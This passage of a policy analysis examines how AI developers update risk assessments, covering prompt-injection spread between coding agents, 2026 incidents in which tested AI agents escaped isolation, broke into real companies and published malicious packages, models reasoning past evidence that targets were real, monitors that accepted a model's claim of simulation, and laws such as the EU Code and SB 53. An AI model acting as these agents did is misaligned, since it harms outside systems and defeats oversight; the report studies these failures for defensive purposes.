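Those benchmarks test one agent at a time. With the new tool, an agent that obeys a planted instruction can pass it on to others. If it sends the instruction to 40 agents, and they are as cautious with it as with a stranger's bug report, then on average 40 × 1/250 = 0.16 of them obey and the attack soon dies out. But agents may trust each other more than strangers. If they obey 1 such message in 25, then on average 40 × 1/25 = 1.6 obey, so each hijacked agent hijacks more than one other and the attack spreads.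 After ten rounds, about 290 agents would on average have written backdoors, and reviewers who miss 1 in 20 would let about 15 of those backdoors through.

| Condition | Version 2 of the coding agent | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No materially different scenario | An attack can spread from one library to others | No |
| Benchmark scores no higher | All scores are equal | Yes |
| No known difference that could increase the risk | The agents can send each other messages | No |

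Version 2 therefore does not qualify for the comparison, so the developer has to assess it in full. Nobody has measured how often agents obey one another, which is the figure that matters most.

The first condition works only if someone thinks of the scenario. The third requires less imagination, because the developer can compare two lists of tools. A team that had never thought of an attack spreading by message would still find the message tool on the second list and have to ask whether it could increase the risk. The comparison can also fail later if new evidence shows that the older model was less safe than the developer believed, as the March tests did for version 1. The developer then has to find another reference model or do the work it skipped.

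### The 2026 incidents

In 2026 several AI agents reached real outside systems while their developers or other researchers were testing, training or using them. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes one case, an attack on Hugging Face on 11–13 July. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of models including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks. The company believed the test environment was isolated, but the agents used a previously unknown flaw to get out and broke into Hugging Face's working systems. METR judged that the agents' main aim was to find out how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause.

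OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring at the time concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which the company considered the riskiest work, and did not cover every run that used tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted the escaped model "was never being monitored". OpenAI's account describes ranking some work as less risky, but does not say that the company had decided an escape was too implausible to consider.

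The news prompted Anthropic to look through its own tests. It began on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic believed that they had no internet access and told the models so, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies the connection was open. Anthropic found these results:

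- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. It then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

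The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. Anthropic's own first search also missed a fourth case, which it found in August. In that case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million flagged by the scan, and found no further cases as serious.

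These tests depended unusually heavily on the assumption that the agents were isolated. In the coding agent's entry, an attack has to get past both a filter and a reviewer. But Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards that accompany its released models, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. That left isolation as the main barrier between the agents and other people's computers, and no one had properly checked it.

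The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported another case on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. A network left open by mistake cannot explain this case, because AISI's researchers had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. AISI found no resulting harm and said the model had not escaped its test environment, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

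Less serious incidents emerged in the autumn. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had interfered with government websites, including those of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms they should not have and bypassed restrictions on public data, in some cases on government websites. The false homicide tip was among the cases it disclosed. *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary) reported that the company said the effects were minimal.

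### Two explanations and their consequences

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. In this account, the models attacked real companies because they reasonably believed that everything they found was part of the exercise. If that explanation were complete, the company would only need to add "someone may leave the network open" to the risk map and check the network before every test.

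By September Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers had restarted the models partway through the recorded runs with altered evidence. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real, it acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whichever way let them continue, and partly to recklessness in pursuit of a task. The company also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them.

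The evidence against the other two models was weaker. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation. The research model stopped by itself in the original run but carried on in most of the reruns, so the original result may have been luck.

The second explanation matters more for the risk map, because a tendency to explain away evidence persists outside the test environment. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything, and calculates that the cyber safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked all three of the incidents it disclosed in July. This is reassuring about hacking, but less so about other kinds of long tasks, where a model can also get stuck and those safeguards may not apply.

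### What the developers changed

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and began requiring stronger isolation for code that models write. It extended monitoring to every training run and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, which it thought might be at the Critical level, it monitored all use with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which may help explain why the company had not monitored everything before.

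The new arrangements were soon tested when, on 20 September, a model in training reached the live internet through a network misconfiguration. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reported. Isolation had failed again, two months after the Hugging Face incident, but this time OpenAI learned of the failure almost at once. In November the company said it should not rely on isolation alone. It now trains frontier models with no live internet access and monitors all internal use that involves tools.

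OpenAI also replayed the recorded Hugging Face attack with the new monitoring system in place. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than the September incident, because OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it designed the system. Anthropic ran a similar check and found that its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Another Anthropic system, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

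Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company introduced that blocking system after the incidents and set conditions that outside partners must meet before they test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Anthropic also moved some evaluations offline, rebuilt others, and signed an agreement giving METR at least eight weeks to investigate, with access to transcripts and staff. OpenAI has gone further with outside assessment, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that METR and three other organisations would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

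Most of these changes are new safeguards, but some alter the risk assessment itself. Anthropic once had reason to regard a test environment of fictional companies as low-risk, since nothing in it was real. It now says that an advanced agent is a substantial threat even in an environment that holds no sensitive information. It had already seen mild forms of biased reasoning and recklessness, but it now thinks their consequences can be more severe than it previously believed. It has also added a new test, a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs about whether the setting is real.

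OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework took effect on 8 July, about two weeks before the company found its first incidents. Its second trigger applies to models that are "internally deployed", and it is unclear whether this includes models that are only being tested. The research model that scanned 9,000 targets was a prototype that Anthropic did not plan to release, so the first trigger would not have applied to it.

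## Changes in attackers, evidence and law

A risk map can also go out of date even if the developer doesn't change its model or products. Its entries rest on assumptions about who might misuse the model, what those people could do without it, and how well tests predict real harm. Events outside the company can make any of these assumptions false. Even if they all still hold, a new law can make the map inadequate by requiring the developer to examine a scenario it had left out.

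### Attackers who do more with the same model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation run through Claude Code, its coding agent. According to the security news site SecureWorld (2025), the attackers automated 80–90% of the intrusion work, from scouting targets to preparing data for removal. They targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. Anthropic attributes the operation with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

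Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains that the company's evaluations had already shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. The company had expected further progress but was struck by how quickly it had happened at scale. Tests of a model's skill can't reveal that a well-funded group is about to organise an operation around that model. A risk map could therefore have had the wrong figure for attackers even if its figure for capability was accurate.

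If the 80–90% refers to working hours (it may not), people did 10–20% of the work, and the same team could run five to ten times as many intrusions. The same increase in attacks on the coding agent would raise the estimated number of backdoors from 0.002 a year to 0.01–0.02, at or above the developer's limit of 0.01, even if the agent, the filter and the reviewer stayed the same.

The figures come from Anthropic, which held the logs but also sells AI for cyber defence. The group targeted 30 organisations but did not necessarily get into all of them. Even so, the case is good evidence that a capable group will hand most of an operation to an AI agent. Many risk maps could previously treat this as a forecast.

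The Code of Practice lists the number, capacity and motivation of potential attackers among its sources of risk. Its grounds for updating a model report include serious incidents involving "a similar model", so other companies that sold coding agents had reason to check their own entries in November 2025, even if nobody had misused their products. A rise in the number of attackers without any incident fits only the last and vaguest of the Code's examples, developments that suggest the assessment is "materially inaccurate".

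The same change affects how developers protect the model itself from theft. The European Commission expects them to plan for outside attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced security professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Ten such people can do more now than in 2024 because they can delegate most of their work to an agent. Two or three people with an agent might also now meet the description, so developers could have to plan for more groups.

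### How soon anyone can download a similar model

Attackers can also switch to another company's model. Open-weight models matter most here, because anyone can download their weights (parameters) and run them privately. The company that released such a model can't stop someone from using it by closing an account, and users can remove the model's safeguards.

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap has widened slightly from Epoch AI's earlier estimate of three months and 7 points.

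The lag is longer for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about open models, estimates that the general gap has been roughly three to seven months since the Chinese model R1 was released. It also warns that such comparisons use simple, standard test set-ups, while developers train their models to work inside products such as Claude Code. A well-equipped attacker might therefore find the gap wider or narrower than the index suggests.

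These figures can help estimate roughly when some assumptions will stop being true. If GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to vetted customers in November 2026, is near the frontier on Epoch's cyber index and the lag holds, anyone will be able to download a similar model by about May or June 2027. A risk map that includes the claim "only customers we have vetted can do this" should give that date beside it. By then, vetting will protect people less, even if it still works perfectly, because attackers will have an alternative.

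Once the alternative exists, the total risk of an attack is higher, but OpenAI's model adds less to it. The developer records a rise or a fall depending on whether it measures the total risk or the model's contribution.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a baseline of what people could do without it. The baseline might be a library and a search engine, or every other AI model already available, and this choice can determine whether the marginal risk is judged large or small.

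Suppose criminals have a 1% chance each year of shutting down a city's water supply with the tools available before any frontier model. A developer will release a model if it adds no more than 0.5 percentage points to that chance. The first model adds 0.4 points, so the developer releases it. A rival then measures its own model against a baseline that includes the first one, finds that it also adds 0.4 points, and releases it. The table shows ten such releases (all numbers are invented).

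| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Added since the previous release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| 2nd | 1.4% | 1.8% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 5th | 2.6% | 3.0% | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 10th | 4.6% | 5.0% | 0.4 points | 4.0 points |

Every developer stayed within its limit, but the city is now five times as likely to lose its water. A risk map would show this increase only if someone had kept the original figure of 1%.

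Two similar models can together increase a risk even though each developer can truthfully report that its own model adds nothing. Suppose that either model alone would raise the risk from 1% to 3%, and that having both makes no further difference. The risk would fall back to 1% only if both were withdrawn, because criminals could use whichever one remained.

There is still a good case for using marginal risk when deciding whether to release a model. If criminals can already download something equally useful, withholding a new model protects nobody and deprives the water company's security staff of a tool for finding and repairing weaknesses. A developer has little control over anyone else's releases, so it makes sense to ask what its own decision will change. Without a baseline, a developer could also treat information that has been in textbooks for fifty years as a risk created by its model.

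But this argument is about release decisions, and a risk map has other uses. A developer needs the total risk to decide how closely to watch a scenario, how much to spend on helping defenders, and when to warn a government that several companies' models have together created a problem. The developer can record both the increase in risk over what is available today and the increase over what was available on a fixed date. The second figure takes little extra work if someone saved the original estimate.

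Baselines can also fall. Suppose a developer releases a model with weak safeguards because a rival's closed model already answers the same dangerous questions. If the rival then fixes its safeguards, that justification no longer holds, and the first developer's model may become the easiest to misuse. An open-weight baseline is more stable because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

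The EU Code applies a moving baseline to its commitment on protecting models from theft. A developer is exempt if its model is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This is sensible because a thief would gain little, but when the exemption starts depends on how capability is measured. A closed model that led the field on 1 January would lose its lead over open-weight models around the start of May on Epoch's general index, but not until July or August on its cyber index. A developer that relaxed its security in May could therefore give thieves access to hacking ability two or three months before they could download it in an open-weight model.

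US state laws set part of the baseline. California's law excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", according to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database. (A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data.) A developer can therefore exclude a risk because the information is in a textbook, but not because a rival's chatbot provides it. This prevents the ratchet in the table for information, but not for agents that carry out attacks themselves, because the exclusion covers only what a model tells people.

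### What a laboratory trial changed

New research can also change an estimate, and the clearest recent example is a study that measured marginal risk directly. AI models had begun to outperform experts on written tests of virology and laboratory troubleshooting, which suggested that they might help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people with almost no laboratory experience would do better with AI help.

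The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, gave them all a four-hour lesson in using AI, and then randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with no one to teach them the work. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

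The participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. (The virus was one that laboratories commonly use as a tool and that isn't known to cause disease.)

| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
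|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The groups were almost equal on the main measure. People with AI did better at growing cells, though the difference was just short of statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059) and significant only among regular attenders (P = 0.025). They also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four tasks after the first, and for 21 of them, more people with AI than without it reached the step. Hong and colleagues pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

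Some details help explain why AI made so little difference. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells is more useful than reading about it. 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture of their work for the models to examine.

A developer whose risk map relied on written tests should lower its estimate of how much those models helped novices, but probably not by much. So few people finished the central tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. An effect of that size would therefore have gone undetected 64% of the time. If AI had no effect at all, the trial would have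 found no significant benefit at least 95% of the time. A developer who started out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should move only to about 60–40 in favour of no effect. (This uses only the fact that the main result was not significant. The slightly worse result of the AI group adds a little more.)

Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the trial's internet group and 27% of its AI group would complete the central tasks. Both figures were much too high, and anyone who had used them to estimate how many novices might succeed would have overstated the number several times over. The predicted ratio between the groups, 2.25, was more accurate. It lies just inside the pooled analysis's range for the central tasks (0.69 to 2.35).

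In the same trial, more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without AI or a teacher, far more than the researchers had expected. For anyone with a laboratory and an internet connection, this weakens the common assumption that such skills are hard to learn without a mentor and that this difficulty protects the public. The trial therefore gave a developer reason to lower its estimate of what AI adds and raise its estimate of what novices can do without it, at least for one step.

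Hong and colleagues conclude that strong scores on written tests may overestimate how much a model helps in a real laboratory. This affects every entry that relied on those tests, including entries for models that were not in the trial. The Code's duty to update a model report in such cases applies whether an entry overstated or understated the risk, so a developer should reopen both kinds.

The trial's results may not carry over to real attacks either. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate tasks, some of which were simplified. Real attackers might be more skilled, more determined or better at using AI. The trial used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. If open-weight models lag by three or four months, people could probably download models of similar general ability around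 the end of 2025, before the paper came out in February 2026. The result is therefore more useful as a baseline for later trials than as reassurance about current models.

Records of real use could help narrow the gap between tests and reality. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the EU's AI Office and companies that had signed the Code discussed in July 2026 how such records could support risk assessment. The records would probably be more informative about common uses, such as coding, than about rare and secret ones, such as making a virus.

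### What the laws require developers to consider

The EU Code's fixed list, as CSET sets out, contains four "specified" risks:

- **Weapons:** helping people to cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
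- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Developers must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that this list expands on what companies were already doing.

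Three US states have passed laws with a narrower focus. The law database AGORA lists California's SB 53 as enacted in September 2025. It deals with "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does at least one of these things:

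1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The engrossed version of Illinois' SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), uses the same definition, though lawmakers could still have amended the bill before the governor signed it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely following the definitions, thresholds and structure of SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's law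 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026), and WXXI News reported in October that developers must register from November 2026.

| | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to consider | Four specified risks, and any others the developer identifies | Catastrophic risk, from three kinds of conduct | Close to California and Illinois | Same as California |
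| Harm threshold | No number; significant impact on the EU market | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Close to California and Illinois | Same as California |
| Framework review | Every 12 months, or sooner on reasonable grounds | At least once a year | Similar structure | At least once a year, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Dates | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Registration from November 2026; in effect January 2027 | In effect January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

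California and Illinois require large developers to review their frameworks every year. Illinois defines these as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company can therefore take on new duties because its revenue rose, without changing its model. The penalty in Illinois is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

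The phrase "single incident" excludes large losses that add up across unconnected attacks. If a hundred criminals each use a model to cause $20 million of damage, the total is $2 billion, but no single incident comes near the threshold unless someone can show that the attacks were connected. The Code has no such limit and treats harm's ability to spread widely as one of the features that make a risk systemic.

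The states' definition also requires "no meaningful human oversight". People still did some of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign, so it probably falls outside that definition even if it caused enough damage. It fits easily under cyber offence in the Code. Whether the coding agent's entry meets the state definition could change with how the customer uses the agent. While a reviewer reads every change, someone is overseeing the agent. If the customer stops reading the changes, a backdoor that injures more than 50 patients looks much more like the conduct the law describes, although a court might still ask whether the attacker who planted the instructions counts as human intervention.

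A developer could satisfy the state laws with a much smaller risk map than the Code requires, though the laws don't prevent it from keeping a larger one.

### Harmful manipulation

The legal lists can diverge widely, for example on manipulation. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's framework covered it but Meta's did not. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion under its Preparedness Framework.

Suppose a political consultant uses an AI assistant to hold private conversations with two million voters in the month before an election. The assistant works out what each person fears and invents a story to match. If 1 in 200 of these voters, or 10,000 people, switches from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 20,000 votes, enough to decide many regional elections.

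Under the Code, the developer can't leave harmful manipulation off its map. It has to write at least one scenario for this risk, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It also has to set capability thresholds, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. A developer may use other criteria if thresholds aren't suitable, but only for risks outside the four, so it has to find a way to measure persuasion even if it thinks doing so is too hard.

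Under the Illinois and California definitions, the same scenario is not a catastrophic risk, because nobody dies, no property is lost, and the consultant is directing the work. A model might instead, without supervision, persuade thousands of pensioners to transfer their savings and take more than $1 billion. Both definitions include theft by false pretence, so the developer would have to consider this scenario if the thefts counted as one incident. The states' laws therefore cover some of the harm a persuasive model can do, but not the harm to an election.

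The Code's wording also leaves a lot open. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025), which campaigns for stronger protection of elections, calls the Code too vague to capture the risks to democracy. The Code includes "democratic processes" among its examples of wider risks, so the Partnership isn't quite right that it mentions risks to democracy only under harmful manipulation, but the complaint about vagueness seems fair. The Code doesn't say how many people make up a "large population" or how much a model must improve on ordinary campaigning. Two developers could test the same model, choose different baselines, and reach opposite conclusions about the two million voters.

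### Whether a new law changes the risk

When a law adds manipulation to its list, the developer's duty to examine that danger changes, but the danger to voters does not increase. If the EU removed manipulation from the Code, the duty would shrink, but the consultant could still deceive two million people. The absence of manipulation from the state laws is therefore poor evidence that it is implausible. It mainly reflects legislators' choice to regulate sudden disasters that they could define by deaths and dollar losses.

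The risk map records severe harm, so this part of it should also leave out possible fines, which only cost the company money. If a developer mixed the two, a scenario could seem more dangerous because Illinois had raised its penalties.

Laws can still change the risk indirectly, through how people respond. A developer that has to test for manipulation may discover a problem and fix it. It may also stop selling to political consultants, which changes who can use the model and for what. Some consultants would then move to an open-weight model, so the total risk would fall by less than the developer's own contribution to it. Each of these effects belongs on the map only once it happens or there is good evidence that it will, not as soon as the law passes.

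A developer can keep the two questions apart by recording, in separate columns beside each scenario, the laws that require the company to examine it and the evidence that it could happen. For the election scenario, a developer that operates in Europe and California might write "required by the EU Code; not a catastrophic risk under SB 53" in the legal column and its test results in the evidence column. If the Code changes, someone updates only the legal column. A developer that has filled in only the legal column hasn't yet assessed the risk, and if the duty ends, it will have no evidence for deciding whether to keep the scenario.

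## How often reviews are due and what developers have promised

The EU Code, California and Illinois all require a developer to review its framework at least once a year. Developers can promise more, by reviewing more often or by naming events that trigger an early review. Scheduled reviews and event-triggered reviews catch different changes, so a framework that relies on only one kind will miss some.

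### Dates and events

A review on a fixed date happens even if nobody has noticed a problem. Suppose the coding agent's customers gradually stop reading the changes it makes. No customer reports this, because none thinks of it as an event. Staff who do a full review every January will probably discover it, provided they ask how customers use the agent. But if the customers stop reading in February, the risk map will be wrong for eleven months, until the next review.

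An event can trigger a review within days, but only if someone notices it and recognises it as a trigger. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, Anthropic didn't find out until August, so a rule requiring a review after every break-in couldn't have led to one before then. A fixed date didn't help either, since Anthropic published a risk report in February without knowing about the break-in.

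Event triggers can also miss a series of small changes. Suppose the developer updates the coding agent five times in a year, and each update makes it 20% more likely to obey a planted instruction. Each update looks unimportant by itself, but together they multiply the rate by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. The agent goes from obeying 1 planted instruction in 250 to obeying 1 in 100, and at that rate the justification in the invented model report fails. A trigger would catch this if it compared each version with the last one assessed in full, rather than with the previous version.

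Anthropic compares each new model with those it has already analysed publicly. It counts a system card, the document that describes a new model and its tests, as a public analysis, so if every release has one, the baseline can rise with every release. This does no harm as long as each card considers the whole risk and not only the change since the last one.

Frequent deadlines can also force staff to rush. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, required the company to test its models every three months. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round three days late, which gave its teams time to improve how they drew out the models' abilities. It also admits that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model make several attempts and keeping the best. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months so that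 staff would not have to rush. This was reasonable at the time, because testing less often is worthwhile if the extra time lets staff find abilities that hurried tests would miss.

### How much can change between reviews

If a measure doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. The table uses two doubling times. The first is four months. The second is 89 days, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave for the length of task that models could complete since 2024. (METR's correction in March lowered the recent values, so the true doubling time is probably a little longer.)

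| Time since the last review | Growth if it doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 7 months | 3.4 times | 5 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 17 times |

The seven-month row applies to Anthropic, which promises a risk report every three to six months. Each report can describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication, so the information in one report can be seven months old just before the next appears.

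A fixed interval also covers more change if progress speeds up. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* describes an 11-week assessment in which METR used confidential research and data from unreleased models. METR found that the benchmark capabilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before. At that rate, the models improve as much in six months as they used to in about eleven. To keep the same amount of change between reviews, Anthropic would have to shorten a six-month interval to about three months, which was its interval for tests until October 2024.

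None of these figures measures growth in risk. How much a longer time horizon matters depends on how long the harmful task is. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model's odds of success equal its time horizon divided by the length of the task, so the chance of success is 50% when the two are equal. Over a year, the horizon grows eightfold, from 4 hours to 32.

| Length of the harmful task | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Growth |
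|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 99% | 1.1 times |
| 2 hours | 67% | 94% | 1.4 times |
| 30 hours | 12% | 52% | 4.4 times |
| 2,000 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 7.9 times |

That year of progress barely helps a criminal with a 15-minute task, but it raises the chance of success on a 30-hour task from about 1 in 8 to slightly better than even. The chance grows nearly eightfold only for tasks far beyond the model's abilities, and it is still small afterwards. A team is also most likely to have left those tasks off its map because the model couldn't do them.

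A scenario's risk also depends on more than whether the model can complete a task. The coding agent's estimate could stay at 0.002 a year while the time horizon grew eightfold, or it could rise twentyfold in a week because a customer stopped reviewing changes. Fast progress is therefore a reason to check the entries sooner, but a developer shouldn't just multiply its risk estimates by the growth in task length.

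### What Anthropic and Meta have promised

Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks combine dates and events differently. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of the company's framework, covers loss of control as well as cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, making it broader than the one METR examined in December 2025.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Meta, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
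| Fixed dates | Risk report every 3–6 months; outside check of whether staff followed the main procedures, about once a year | Review of the framework at least once a year |
| Events | Release of a significantly more capable model; internal use of a significantly riskier one | Release of a new or substantially updated model; new tools or types of input that materially increase relevant capabilities; major incidents; wider access |
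| Deadline after an event | 30 days for a model in internal use | "Promptly" for updates to an existing report |
| Who approves | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief AI Officer, supported by the Director of Alignment and Risk |

Meta reviews its framework yearly and also promises a "preparedness report" on the risks of each frontier model it releases, so it is faster than the first row suggests. Meta's and OpenAI's triggers handle affordances better than Anthropic's do. For example, Meta may have to produce a new or updated report when it adds a code-execution tool or moves a model from closed to open release.

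Anthropic's promises are easier to check than Meta's, because an outsider can count 30 days or six months but can't easily show that Meta failed to act "promptly". Meta also says it will publish reports in the listed circumstances "as appropriate", which lets the company decide that a report isn't needed.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must explicitly approve the risk report when marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from rival models. The extra approval is sensible because anyone who wants to release a model can conveniently argue that rival models are just as dangerous.

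### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve companies' written commitments with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, who work at or with SaferAI, scored each company on 65 weighted criteria. For each score, they gave supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

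Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51%, the overall score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

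The twelve companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another. Seven scored zero on internal audit, for example, although it is an ordinary practice elsewhere. Copying would help much less with risk analysis, because none of the twelve has written down much of what the criteria require.

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to find previously unknown risks. Their frameworks focused on fixed categories, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and didn't define a process for detecting new threats. More frequent reviews would not make the list of risks complete, because a developer could retest every known risk each month and still never discover one that wasn't listed.

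Meta now promises part of the missing process. It holds periodic workshops with experts to look for new catastrophic outcomes and scenarios, and designs tests for any they find. Anthropic requires each risk report to state the criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. Readers can use those criteria to question the list, but general criteria for including risks don't necessarily explain why a particular one was excluded.

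The scores cover only what companies have promised, and a company may run tests that are not in its framework or neglect tests that are. Stelling and colleagues also checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Three of them, Siméon Campos, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, had helped write the framework used as the benchmark, so a company with a different but sound approach might score poorly. I would therefore put less weight on the exact percentages than on the near absence of any commitment to look for unknown risks.

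Anthropic and Meta have since rewritten their frameworks, so their scores probably describe documents that are no longer in force.

### A published reassessment from Shanghai

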